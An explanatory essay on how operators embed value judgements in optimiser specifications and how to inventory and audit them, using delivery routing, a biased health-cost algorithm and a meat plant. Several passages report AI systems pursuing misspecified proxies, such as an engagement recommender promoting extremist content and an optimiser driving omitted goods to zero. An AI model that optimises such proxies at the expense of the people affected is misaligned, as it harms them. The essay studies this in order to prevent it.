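# Value judgements in the objectives of deployed optimisers: how to find, review and contest them

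## What an operator decides when configuring an optimiser

An optimiser is software that searches a set of possible decisions for the one with the best score. Delivery firms use optimisers to plan routes, gig platforms use them to allocate jobs, and social media companies use them to rank posts. The search may use a mathematical solver, a ranking formula or a model that has learned from data. Before the search can run, somebody has to write a specification that defines what counts as a good score, which decisions are off limits and how to turn events into numbers. A small change to a route planner's specification can make customers wait longer or get a driver home an hour earlier.

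The operator is the organisation or person that configures an optimiser and runs it on real people or goods. The developer is whoever wrote the software. Affected people are all those whose time, money, safety or attention depends on the result, such as a delivery firm's drivers and customers. Writers on AI sometimes merge operator and developer. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) uses "operator" for the entity that creates, runs and controls a system, though it notes that these could be separate parties. In commercial planning software, the developer and operator are often separate. *Balancing different optimization goals*, a guide from the planning software company Timefold, raises the problem of weighing an extra kilometre against an extra minute of overtime and leaves the answer to the business using the software.

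### Three plans for one day's deliveries

Suppose a delivery firm uses an optimiser to choose between three workable plans for one day. The firm scores each plan at 25 euros per paid driver hour plus w euros per late minute, and chooses the one with the lowest score.

| Plan | Paid driver hours | Late minutes | Longest shift | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 300 | 11 h | **1,150** | 1,300 |
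| B | 44 | 120 | 10 h | 1,160 | **1,220** |
| C | 47 | 90 | 8 h | 1,220 | 1,265 |

With w at 0.5, Plan A wins by 10 euros. With w at 1, Plan B wins by 45. The roads, the parcels and the drivers are the same in both runs. One number accounts for the 180 minutes of lateness that customers avoid under B, and for the hour that comes off the longest shift. (Somewhere between 0.5 and 1 lies the weight at which A and B tie.)

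None of the three plans is best on every count. A has the fewest paid hours, C has the least lateness and the shortest long shift, and B is in between. All three are Pareto optimal, a term that Champion (2025) takes from the optimisation literature in *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning*. This means that no other plan on the list improves on one count without getting worse on another. An operator can use arithmetic to eliminate a plan that loses on every count, but needs priorities to choose among the rest. Champion describes two kinds of method for this. The decision-maker either states priorities before the search and gets one answer, or sees several answers and chooses afterwards. An operator that fixed w at 0.5 last January set its priorities before the search, and may never have looked at Plan B.

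### The parts of the specification

The decision variable is whatever the optimiser may change. Here, it is which driver makes which stops and in what order. Everything else stays fixed, including the number of vans and the delivery slots offered on the website. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) points out that choosing the decision variable narrows the inquiry to comparing the available options and skips the question of who ought to control them. If parcels arrive late because the sales team promises one-hour slots, no value of w will fix that.

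The objective is the formula that the optimiser minimises or maximises, and the weights are the numbers that multiply its terms. Both 25 and w are weights, and only their ratio matters, since doubling both leaves the ranking of plans unchanged. In Timefold's software, every active soft constraint, the company's name for a goal that adds to the score, starts with a weight of 1, although one may count kilometres, another minutes and a third the number of employees affected. An operator who keeps these defaults is therefore still accepting a set of trade-offs. The company says it designs the goals to balance as well as possible at the default weights, but warns that the defaults may not suit a given business.

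A constraint is a condition that every permitted plan must meet, whatever its score. A ten-hour limit on shifts would rule out Plan A at any value of w. Operators can often express the same concern as either a constraint or a cost in the score. In Google's *Example* on delivery time windows, the software skips a shipment it cannot deliver within a hard window, while a soft window allows late delivery at a penalty. According to Google's *Cost model*, the guide to the costs in its route-planning service, a shipment is mandatory if the operator leaves its skip-penalty field empty. If the operator enters zero instead, the software always skips that shipment unless another constraint requires it.

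Feature definitions are the rules that turn events into the numbers in the formula. A rule for lateness, for example, might ignore the first fifteen minutes of each delay. If Plan A's 300 late minutes come from thirty customers who each wait ten minutes past their slot, that rule reduces the total to zero, and Plan A scores 1,000 and wins however large w is. The operator also decides which hours count. Google offers one cost per hour that covers driving, waiting, visits and breaks, and another that covers only driving. If the operator uses only the second, a driver's forty-minute wait at a locked loading bay adds nothing to the score.

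The time horizon is the period over which the optimiser adds up the score, here one day. Because the formula starts afresh each morning, it scores a driver's single eleven-hour shift on a Tuesday the same as their fifth in a row. Laufer and colleagues warn that a decision that is optimal once can do harm when an operator repeats it. Their example is PredPol, a predictive policing product trained on historical data. Later modelling studies showed how such software can send police back to places where they had already recorded crime, with each round influencing the next.

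Finally, the operator decides whose outcomes the score includes. The delivery firm's formula covers its wage bill and late deliveries. It counts drivers only as a cost, even though a driver might be glad of the extra paid hour. Leaving out drivers' fatigue gives it a weight of zero, so two plans with the same wages and lateness score the same whether the longest shift is eight hours or eleven. The formula also omits the people who live along the route. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) observed that an objective which covers one aspect of a large environment may implicitly express indifference about the others.

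Timefold's *Adjusting constraints at runtime* says that setting weights often involves negotiation between stakeholders, and recommends a screen where business managers can adjust them. Elsewhere in its manual, Timefold advises against spending time on weights at the start of a project, arguing that an inaccurate weight does less damage than a mediocre algorithm. This is reasonable engineering advice because weights are easy to change later, but it means a system can easily go live with weights that nobody has debated.

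Language models have added another way for that to happen. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) describes the now common practice of having a model translate a written description of a problem into a mathematical one. It points out that when the translation is done in one shot from an ambiguous or incomplete description, there is no step for discovering what the decision-maker wants. If a dispatcher asks for "low costs and happy customers", the request doesn't specify the weight w, which still has to be set.

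### Facts and values in the same number

A specification can contain both factual assumptions and value judgements. Timing stops can disprove the assumption that a stop takes three minutes, but no measurement can settle whether a customer's minute is worth less than a driver's. To tell them apart, a reviewer can ask what evidence would lead the operator to change a given number. Some simplifications are purely factual. Laufer and colleagues describe a logistics company that assumes constant fuel consumption per mile to save a great deal of measuring, although real consumption varies with speed and traffic lights.

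Many numbers are harder to sort. Google illustrates its cost settings with a dog daycare business that picks up dogs by truck. The driver earns 27 dollars an hour, so an hour costs 27. A customer whose dog isn't picked up gets a 40-dollar discount, so a skipped dog costs 40. (One table in the guide lists this penalty as 10, a mistake that would make the software skip more dogs, but the sample request uses 40.) The 40 is correct as bookkeeping, but the software skips a pickup whenever it costs more than the penalty, so the 40 also stands for every other way a missed pickup affects the owner, who may have to stay home from work.

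*Monetisation and Cost Function Scalarisation Cannot Guarantee Valid Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* (2026) considers both financial cost and what that cost is worth to somebody. It describes a weighted cost function as an implicit model of preferences, even when its units are not money. It also argues that such a function is not a valid way to combine several people's preferences, and proposes a replacement, but readers can accept the narrower claim without accepting this argument. Timefold takes a similar view for practical reasons, and says that pricing every goal in a currency is much the same as choosing the weights.

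The delivery firm's w combines a fact and a value judgement. Suppose last year's accounts show that the firm paid 0.5 euros in refunds per late minute. w is that figure multiplied by k, the importance of a customer's lost time relative to the refund. If k is 1, w is 0.5 and Plan A wins, but if k is 2, w is 1 and Plan B wins. A manager who enters 0.5 and labels it "cost of lateness" has chosen k = 1, and the label makes that choice look like a figure from the accounts department. *OptArgus* (2026), which catalogues the errors that language models make when they write optimisation models, includes this confusion between importance weights and conversion factors.

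Allowing three minutes per stop also involves a value judgement. Three minutes may be an accurate average, but if stops in buildings without a lift take six, a driver whose round is full of such buildings will run behind all day. An operator choosing whether to plan for the average stop or the slow one is partly deciding who absorbs the overrun.

### Where judgement enters: modelling, measurement, computing, application

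Laufer and colleagues divide the use of an optimiser into four stages and look for value judgements in each. Modelling sets the decision variable, the objective and the constraints. Measurement connects the model's symbols to the world and leaves out most of the world's detail. For example, a transit planner's model may represent a bus only by its capacity, route and fuel level.

Computing a solution can also involve a value judgement. Many problems are too hard to solve exactly, so modellers replace them with easier ones (a relaxation) or accept an answer within some guaranteed distance of the best (an approximation). Both methods assume that a nearly optimal decision is good enough. In the delivery example, a solver that guarantees a score within 1% of the best could return Plan B instead of Plan A at w = 0.5, because 1,160 is less than 1% above 1,150. The plans' scores are nearly equal,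 but customers face two and a half times as much lateness under one plan as under the other.

At the application stage, somebody decides to act on the answer. Laufer and colleagues object here to using "optimal" as a justification. Swapping "minimise" for "maximise" makes the worst plan the optimal one. With a narrow enough set of options and a suitable objective, any decision is the solution to some optimisation problem. A manager who already prefers Plan A can then set w to 0.5 and present A as the result of a calculation.

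Their most useful contrast is between two ways a city can provide transport. It can contract with private companies, which maximise profit subject to a required level of access for low-income neighbourhoods, or it can run a public agency, which maximises access subject to a budget. Both arrangements involve access and money, but the resulting levels of access can be vastly different because a constraint doesn't affect the choice among options that satisfy it. Solutions therefore tend to end up right at the limit. For example, a profit-seeking housing developer with a quota of rent-stabilised flats builds only as many of them as the quota requires.

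The delivery plans show the same effect. If the operator minimises the score at w = 0.5 and allows no shift over eleven hours, the optimiser selects Plan A, whose longest shift is eleven hours. If the operator instead minimises the longest shift and caps the wage bill at 1,200 euros, the optimiser selects Plan C, whose longest shift is eight hours and whose wage bill is 1,175 euros. Both specifications contain terms for money and shift length, so a reviewer who checks only that driver welfare is included would pass them both.

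Laufer and colleagues argue from toy examples and other people's case studies, and they call for empirical work on how organisations use optimisation in practice. Their account is good for locating judgements, but it doesn't show how often operators get them wrong.

### Misspecified objectives and disputed ones

People worried that machines would pursue the wrong goal before they had technical terms for the problem. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity that bankrupts its owner by making far more bottles than can be sold. He compared such machines to fairy-tale magic that follows instructions literally. More than half a century later, Amodei and colleagues listed a designer specifying the wrong formal objective among the causes of accidents in machine learning. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues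 (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, made the idea precise by distinguishing the proxy reward a designer writes down from the true reward the designer has in mind. The proxy is misspecified when it differs from the true reward. In their example, a robot's designer penalises grass but never thinks of lava, and the robot drives into the lava.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorted such errors into three types, which correspond closely to parts of a specification. The designer may give the right considerations the wrong relative importance (weights), measure a concept by the wrong quantity (feature definitions), or measure it over too narrow a domain (the time horizon, or the people included). The experimenters trained agents on nine faulty proxies and then graded them by the true reward, which they could do because they had written that reward themselves. A delivery firm has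 no true reward to check against, and its managers, drivers and customers may each want a different one.

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, treat a recommender system that maximises engagement, and so promotes extremist content, as misspecified. They presume that the designers wanted engagement without radicalisation but failed to specify that. Korinek and Balwit tell almost the same story about a fictional developer called Mark, who learns that his engagement-maximising system is increasing political polarisation and leaves it running. They argue that the system does its assigned job but lacks "social alignment", meaning consistency with the goals of society, including everyone the system affects. The two accounts differ on what the operator wanted, though Rudner and Toner accept that a well-specified objective can do harm if its designer is indifferent to the harm.

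Current usage puts both ideas under one heading. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, defines validation as ensuring that a specification meets the needs of "the user, developer, or society". The "or" matters because it leaves open whose needs the specification must meet. The document notes that a specification can go wrong even when it serves one person with fixed preferences. It describes disagreement among many people about how AI should behave as fundamentally unsolvable, though institutions such as voting give people an accepted way to proceed.

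A reviewer needs different remedies for the two problems. Suppose the delivery firm's manager wants w = 1 per late minute, but the software receives lateness in hours. Plan A then scores 1,005 against 1,102 for Plan B, and A wins by mistake. This is a misspecified objective, and the manager will want it fixed once somebody points it out. Now suppose the manager set w to 0.5 on purpose, knowing about the 300 late minutes and the eleven-hour shift. The specification is what the operator intended, but the driver and the customers can still dispute it, and debugging or checking training data won't address their objections.

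The formula alone may not show a reviewer whether an omission was careless or deliberate. Laufer and colleagues give the example of a shirt company whose optimiser picks the cheapest textile supplier, a factory with dangerous working conditions. Leaving those conditions out of the objective was careless if the designer did not know about them and deliberate if the designer did. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so the reviewer has to find out what the designer knew at the time.

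## What a training-data audit can and cannot find

A training-data audit checks the data a model learned from for errors, gaps, bias and unlawful use. It can help find value judgements in the specifications of some systems, but not all. It would miss the delivery firm's weight w, because that came from a manager. But in a well-known case from American health care, researchers used data to show that a company had chosen a poor target for prediction.

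A training-data audit can find serious faults. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a risk-scoring tool that authorities now use across the United States, although its developers built and validated it on a small sample of defendants in Ohio. Anyone who asked where the records came from would spot the gap. A bigger sample may not close it. The Public Safety Assessment draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 US jurisdictions, yet some places that use it have less than a tenth of the rate of violent reoffending found in those cases, so its cut-offs lead courts there to detain too many people.

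An auditor can also look for mistakes in the labels, the recorded answers that a model learns to predict. These checks all test whether the data match the world, so an auditor can complete them without asking whether the operator should be predicting what the labels record.

### Systems with no training data

Wang and colleagues distinguish software that applies a rule people have already written, such as Indiana's system for deciding who is eligible for welfare, from software that works out a rule from past examples. Only the second kind has training data to audit. The delivery firm's solver has none, because it was not trained. An auditor should still check its addresses, travel times and stop lengths, since a wrong travel time produces a bad plan, but that check will not cover w.

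Hand-written rules can also produce wrong results from correct records. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, recount Human Rights Watch's findings on Universal Credit, a British benefits system. The software calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages received in a one-month window. If a claimant received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April, both could fall in the same window, and the software would then calculate a monthly income of £2,000 and reduce the benefit. Both records were correct, so the fault lay in how the software defined monthly income. Jacobs and Wallach point out that the developers could have caught it by moving the start of the window and checking whether the calculated income changed.

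Specialists may not be looking for this kind of fault. Laufer and colleagues observe that optimisation researchers mostly study how to solve problems, and take for granted that the quantities in those problems are well defined and measurable.

### Accurate records and a poor target

American health systems run care-management programmes that offer patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to decide who gets them. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one commercial product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). By industry estimates, products of this type score about 200 million people a year.

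The software used one year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical spending the following year. At the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically put a patient forward for the programme, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider the programme for them.

The programme was meant for people with the greatest health needs, and the software ranked them by expected cost. This seemed reasonable, because sick people do cost more and the programme was partly meant to save money. The Society of Actuaries also judged the ten most widely used products by how well they predicted cost.

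The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. An auditor who checked predictions against bills would have passed the software. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions, probably partly because of barriers to care and lower trust in the health system. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore tend to rank a Black patient below an equally sick White one.

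To see how much the choice of label mattered, the researchers trained three new models that differed only in their label. They then looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
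| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The models differed much less in how well they found expensive or sick patients, so someone choosing between them by accuracy could easily have missed the racial gap.

The rise from 17.7% to 46.5% reported in the paper's abstract comes from a different exercise, a simulation using the original scores. Where a White patient above the cut-off was healthier than a Black patient below it, the researchers swapped the two, and they continued until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The result measures the size of the health gap at the cut-off. The researchers did not get it by retraining a model, so it is a mistake to quote it as the effect of changing the target.

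Doctors did little to correct the ranking. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked at random among patients with similar scores. Selecting the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions would have raised the share to 29.2%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut their measure of bias by 84%. (An index of health and cost needs a rule for combining them, so the repair contains a new weight for a reviewer to ask about.)

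This case counts both for and against the claim about training-data audits. Black patients did cost less at the same level of illness, so the bills were accurate, and correcting or adding to them would not have helped. But the researchers used data to find the fault, by comparing the target, cost, with health. They could do so only because the hospital also held diagnoses and laboratory results, and because they thought to make that comparison.

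Others have since made this comparison easier to repeat. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a metric called AEquity and reports that 1,024 patients, half of them Black, were enough to identify the biased target among the same three labels. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) includes a question on whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs, so an auditor who works through it does more than check records.

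Sometimes, though, nobody has recorded the outcome that people want to predict. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, discusses a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could decide whom to admit. There was no reason to doubt the death records, but one model learned that asthma lowered the risk of dying. Conversations with physicians suggested that fewer asthmatics died because hospitals treated them more intensively. The physicians wanted to know who would die if every patient received the same care, and no hospital has a record of that. Tal argues that this kind of mismatch between the recorded outcome and the one people want to predict persists even when the labels are perfect.

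### Whether a measure matches its name

Social scientists have a vocabulary for what went wrong with cost. A construct is a concept that nobody can observe directly, such as health need. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept whose name it carries. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects, and a reviewer can turn each one into a question:

- Face validity: do the numbers look plausible? Costs do, since sicker people usually cost more.
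- Content validity: does the measure cover the whole concept and nothing else? Cost also reflects how easily a patient can get care.
- Convergent validity: does it agree with established measures of the same concept?
- Discriminant validity: does it pick up something it shouldn't? Predicted cost was related to race in a way that illness could not explain.
- Predictive validity: does it forecast related facts that are not part of the measure? Black and White patients with the same predicted cost differed in health.
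- Hypothesis validity: does it bear out what researchers already believe about the concept? A measure of social status, for instance, should link low status to poor health.
- Consequential validity: what happens to people once somebody uses it?

Agreement between measures can mislead because they may share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending and counts arrests as crimes. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that rely on arrests, but all of them would miss crimes that led to no arrest. Ten health products could likewise agree because they all predict cost.

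Jacobs and Wallach's framework is still in use, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other systems' output. It is useful in a specification review mainly because it separates disputes about how to measure an agreed concept from disputes about which concept to measure. Evidence can do a lot to settle the first kind, but the second kind is about values, and Jacobs and Wallach want people to argue about those openly instead of through mathematics. If a hospital says that its programme exists to reduce spending, predicted cost may be a decent measure, and a critic's objection is to the aim. Comparing the labels then shows what each aim would mean for patients, but not which aim the hospital should choose.

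### Accurate predictions with hand-set weights

Many systems use a learned model for only part of the calculation. Suppose the delivery firm trains a model to forecast lateness, and the forecasts are exactly right. An auditor could approve every record behind those forecasts, and the choice between Plans A and B would still depend on w. Recommender systems similarly multiply predictions of what a user will do by weights that somebody chose.

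Even when there is no explicit weight, an operator must decide what to do with a prediction. Wang and colleagues give the example of a student who plans to move to another city, and whom a model correctly predicts is likely to drop out. Extra help would do more for a student who is struggling with the work. Helping the students with the highest predicted risk is therefore a further choice, and it may be a poor one even if the predictions are accurate.

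However, the weight w does have training data if the firm estimates it from its dispatchers' past decisions. An auditor can then ask which dispatchers made those decisions and what they were told to prioritise.

### What optimisation can do to an omitted good

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved how far an optimiser can push something its objective leaves out. In their model, a person values L different goods but the objective covers only J of them, with J smaller than L. They make four main assumptions:

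- The person is better off with more of any good, other things equal.
- All the goods draw on limited resources, so at the limit more of one means less of another.
- Each good has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The score rises with every good in the objective, and the optimiser keeps going until it reaches or approaches the best possible score.

Under these assumptions, if the optimiser settles on a final state, every omitted good is at its floor. If an omitted good were above its floor, the optimiser could still raise the score by reducing that good slightly and spending the freed resources on a good that counts, so it would not have settled.

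Their illustration is a content recommender whose designer values advertising income, good-quality engagement, varied content and a healthy community. The designer's utility is the sum of the four amounts. None can fall below zero, and their squares may not add up to more than 100. The optimiser's score is the sum of income and engagement only. Suppose the amounts start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. If the optimiser raises income and engagement equally while lowering the other two equally, the total climbs to 20, when all four stand at 5. The score is then only 10 and can still rise, so the optimiser continues until income and engagement are about 7.1 each and the others are zero. The score and the total are now both 14.1, so the designer is worse off than at the start. Someone who evaluated the recommender halfway through would have seen a higher total and called it a success.

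An omitted good can reach its floor without disaster, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge, but a further theorem gives the conditions for unlimited harm. For every level of utility u, the set of feasible states worth at least u must be compact, which loosely means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. If the floor of the omitted good is also low enough, the optimiser eventually lowers the person's utility to any given level or below. Neither theorem involves measurement error, so cleaner data would not prevent the loss.

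Real systems often break the model's assumptions. Goods can improve together even when the score omits one of them. The delivery firm's score omits fatigue, but with w at 3 the optimiser selects Plan C, which has the shortest long shift, because the plans with less lateness also have shorter shifts. The firm has only three plans, so its optimiser can't trade off fatigue in small steps. A limit on working hours would raise the minimum rest that drivers get. Some researchers would weaken the search itself, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several works that discuss limiting optimisation power as a safeguard. The model also counts only one person's utility, whereas a delivery manager may lose nothing when drivers get tired.

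Adding the missing goods to an objective does not always make it safe. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report a criticism by Neth (2026) that the model covers only objectives which omit something. They find conditions under which an objective can depend on every good and still lead to catastrophe. They also imagine an agent controlling a railway junction with four possible switch settings. The agent's values match people's on three settings, but it gives the highest value to the fourth, which makes two trains crash. This agent would pass a check that required 75% agreement, yet an optimiser would choose the fourth setting. The example proves that such an objective can exist, but does not show that one is likely.

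Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is to hold the goods that the objective omits at their present level, for example by forbidding shifts longer than last year's. The second is to revise the objective regularly so that it covers the goods that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. Regular revision guarantees improvement only if the optimiser wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for people to respond. Both remedies require somebody to monitor goods that are not in the objective.

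### What outcome audits add

An outcome audit checks what a running system does to different people, regardless of how anyone specified it. It works on a routing solver as well as on a learned model, and can cover things of value that the objective omits. The delivery firm's auditor could compare lateness by district, or list every driver's longest shift.

Finding the cause is harder. A low w, a lateness rule that ignores short delays and a mix-up between minutes and hours can each lead the firm's optimiser to select Plan A, and customers wait just as long each time. But the remedy might be an argument with the manager, a new definition of lateness or a corrected unit. Obermeyer and colleagues make this point about earlier research on proprietary algorithms: outsiders could document disparities, but without the training data, objective function and prediction method they could only guess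 at the mechanism. They could explain the hospital's results because they had all three. (Outsiders can sometimes estimate hidden weights from a system's decisions, but that takes a separate investigation.)

An outcome auditor must also choose which outcome to compare. Journalists found that COMPAS wrongly gave high risk scores to Black defendants more often than to White defendants. Its maker replied that a high score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. As Jacobs and Wallach explain, a system like COMPAS can't meet both standards when the groups' reoffending rates differ, so choosing between them is a value judgement. In the hospital, an auditor would have found almost no disparity by comparing costs but a large one by comparing illness.

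A specification audit starts instead with the objective, weights, constraints and feature definitions. The hospital case shows how the three kinds of audit work together.

| Audit | What the auditor examines | What it shows in the hospital case | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The records the model learned from | The bills are accurate | Whether cost is a suitable target |
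| Outcome | Results for different groups of people | Black patients are sicker than White patients with the same score | Which choice caused the gap |
| Specification | The objective, weights, constraints and feature definitions | The software ranks patients by predicted spending | How many people lose out, and by how much |

A training-data audit will not reveal a weight or limit that an operator set by hand, or something the operator left out of the objective. It can expose a poor choice of target, provided that the auditor questions the target as well as the records and has data on an alternative. Somebody must still decide which target the system should serve.

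## Listing every choice in the specification

An auditor can't examine a specification until somebody has written it down, and its parts may be scattered across source code, settings screens, spreadsheets and dispatchers' habits. The first task of a review is therefore to write a list with one entry for each choice that could change which decision the optimiser selects. Eight places are worth searching for these choices.

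| Place | What to look for | Example from the delivery firm |
|---|---|---|
| Objective code | Every term the program adds to the score | 25 euros × paid hours + w × late minutes |
| Configuration files | Values the program reads when it starts | w is 0.5 at one depot and 1 at another |
| Vendor defaults | Settings that nobody touched | A goal still at the supplier's weight of 1 |
| Penalty constants | Large numbers that stand in for prohibitions | 10,000 euros for a skipped parcel |
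| Eligibility filters | Rules that remove people or options before scoring | New drivers never get city-centre rounds |
| Metric definitions | Rules for counting events | The clock stops at arrival, or at handover |
| Experiment rules | The result that decides whether a change stays | Keep a new weight if wages per parcel fall |
| Manual overrides | Changes that staff make to the optimiser's answer | A dispatcher swaps two rounds by hand |

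Experiment rules are easy to forget because they are outside the optimiser. Suppose the firm tries w = 1 at half its depots and keeps whichever weight gives the lower wage bill. Plan A costs 1,000 euros in wages and Plan B costs 1,100, so this rule selects w = 0.5 however long customers wait.

Filters are easy to miss for a different reason. They remove people before any scoring, so an auditor who studies the scores never sees those people. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) treats the choice of which cases get a prediction at all, the "prediction universe", as one of three main decisions in setting up a prediction task, alongside what to predict and which inputs to use.

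### What to record for each choice

Here is a completed entry for late minutes, with invented details where the earlier example left them open.

| Field | Entry for "late minutes" |
|---|---|
| Definition | For each stop, the minutes from the end of the promised slot to the driver's scan at the door, added up over the day. Early arrivals count as zero. No grace period. |
| Unit | Minutes. The weight is in euros per minute. |
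| Value | 0.5 |
| Who set it, and when | The operations manager, last January |
| Reason | Refunds in the previous year came to 0.5 euros per late minute. The manager valued customers' time at exactly the refund. |
| Alternatives rejected | A weight of 1, which selects Plan B; a fifteen-minute grace period. Nobody considered charging more per minute for long waits. |
| Who bears the cost | Customers, who wait 300 minutes in total under Plan A and 120 under Plan B. The driver with the longest shift, who works eleven hours instead of ten. |
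| Next review | 1 March, or earlier if the refund policy changes |

The definition and the value belong in the same entry because a change to either can undo the effect of the other. The reason has two sentences so that a reader can see which part came from the accounts and which part the manager decided. If nobody considered any alternatives, writing "none considered" under rejected alternatives is more useful than inventing an explanation for the auditor.

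Things the formula leaves out need entries too. The firm's inventory should list driver fatigue with a value of zero. The field for the person who chose that value may well be blank.

### How a business goal became a credit score

What a system predicts may be the hardest choice to record, because a team can reach it through a series of small substitutions. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, followed one such series during six months of fieldwork, in which one of them worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. Its managers hoped to improve the "quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them. The project then went through four steps:

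1. The business team decided that a good lead was a person whom a dealer could finance.
2. Dealers had different approval rules, so the task became predicting which dealer would finance which person.
3. Few dealers shared their decisions with CarCorp, so the team turned to credit scores as a substitute.
4. CarCorp had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, as ranges that different suppliers had drawn differently. Market research suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances, so the team set out to predict who was above 500.

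Many people fell in the range from 476 to 525, which straddles the cut-off, and the best model did only slightly better than a coin toss. The company eventually halted the project.

Each step had a practical reason, such as missing data or the price of buying more. The staff never explicitly debated the ethics, though the steps changed who stood to gain. In the second version, CarCorp would have sent most people to the dealer most likely to lend to them. In the last, it would have dropped everyone whose credit score it predicted to be below 500, even if dealers had financed such people before. Passi and Barocas don't conclude that the earlier version was fairer. That version would have repeated the dealers' past preferences, including any prejudices, while the credit-score version might have introduced dealers to customers they would otherwise have ignored.

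This is a single project that never went live, although Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in the company's other work. They also quote an earlier warning that teams make many of these decisions early and quickly, and rarely revisit them. An inventory entry containing only "credit score above 500" would leave out most of what happened, so the entry for a prediction target should list each substitution and the reason for it.

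### Weights that change with the buying strategy

Even a complete list of the terms in an objective may not describe what an optimiser did on a particular day. *Purchase and Production Optimization in a Meat Processing Plant* describes an optimiser that Vlk, Šůcha and colleagues (2025) built for a Czech company, which has been running it in test operation. It plans how many pigs to slaughter, how to process the carcasses and what meat to buy. Its objective adds up five terms: the cost of purchases, the value of goods left in stock, and penalties for leftovers that sell slowly, for fresh leftovers that spoil quickly and for failing to use up the oldest stock.

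The company stores several sets of weights and switches between them as its buying strategy and stock levels change. The two money terms always carry the highest weights. The purchasing manager can turn the other three terms on or off, so the penalties for waste in the code may have had no effect on a given plan.

The researchers tried fourteen sets of weights on the company's data. With all five weights at 1, purchases cost 3.4% more than in the cheapest possible plan. Raising the weights on both money terms to 100 changed almost nothing, because those terms were already much larger than the other three. Raising only the purchase weight to 100 more than doubled the value of leftover stock compared with its minimum, and pushed the penalty for fast-spoiling leftovers to about 36 times its minimum. Purchases had a weight of 100 in both cases, so a reader who saw only that weight could not tell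 which plan the company got. A list of choices therefore needs to include every weight and the typical size of each term.

Freshness also depends on a less conspicuous number, the 5,000 by which the formula divides shelf life when calculating the penalty per unit for fast-spoiling goods. The penalty shrinks as shelf life grows. Vlk and colleagues chose 5,000 by observation, to keep the model's numbers in a reasonable range. If shelf life were in days, products that keep for 5 days and for 50 days would get almost equal penalties, 0.999 and 0.990. With a divisor of 50, the penalties would be 0.905 and 0.368. The divisor therefore affects how much the plan favours food that keeps longer, though an engineer may regard it as a technical detail.

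The company also overrides the optimiser. It sometimes slaughters more pigs than would be most profitable, to protect its reputation as a full-scale meat processor and keep its number of employees stable. Neither aim has a term in the objective, so someone who listed only the five terms would wrongly conclude that the company gave its workforce no weight.

### Reward Reports as a living record

When a system's settings change, the record of them needs updating too. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposed a document for designers to write before they deploy a reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error in pursuit of a numerical reward. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, developed this into a record that designers keep updating after launch. A Reward Report tracks what a system optimises for, the assumptions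 behind that choice and what happens once people use the system. The format also suits systems that don't use reinforcement learning, if someone repeatedly adjusts them in response to results.

Gilbert and colleagues explain that a new model card (a standard summary of a trained model) for each version would not be enough, because model cards leave out why the designers chose a particular learning method, what they expected of it and what evidence would challenge their assumptions. The last of these would be a good addition to the inventory. For late minutes, the manager could write that the weight should be reviewed if customers start cancelling their accounts after one late delivery.

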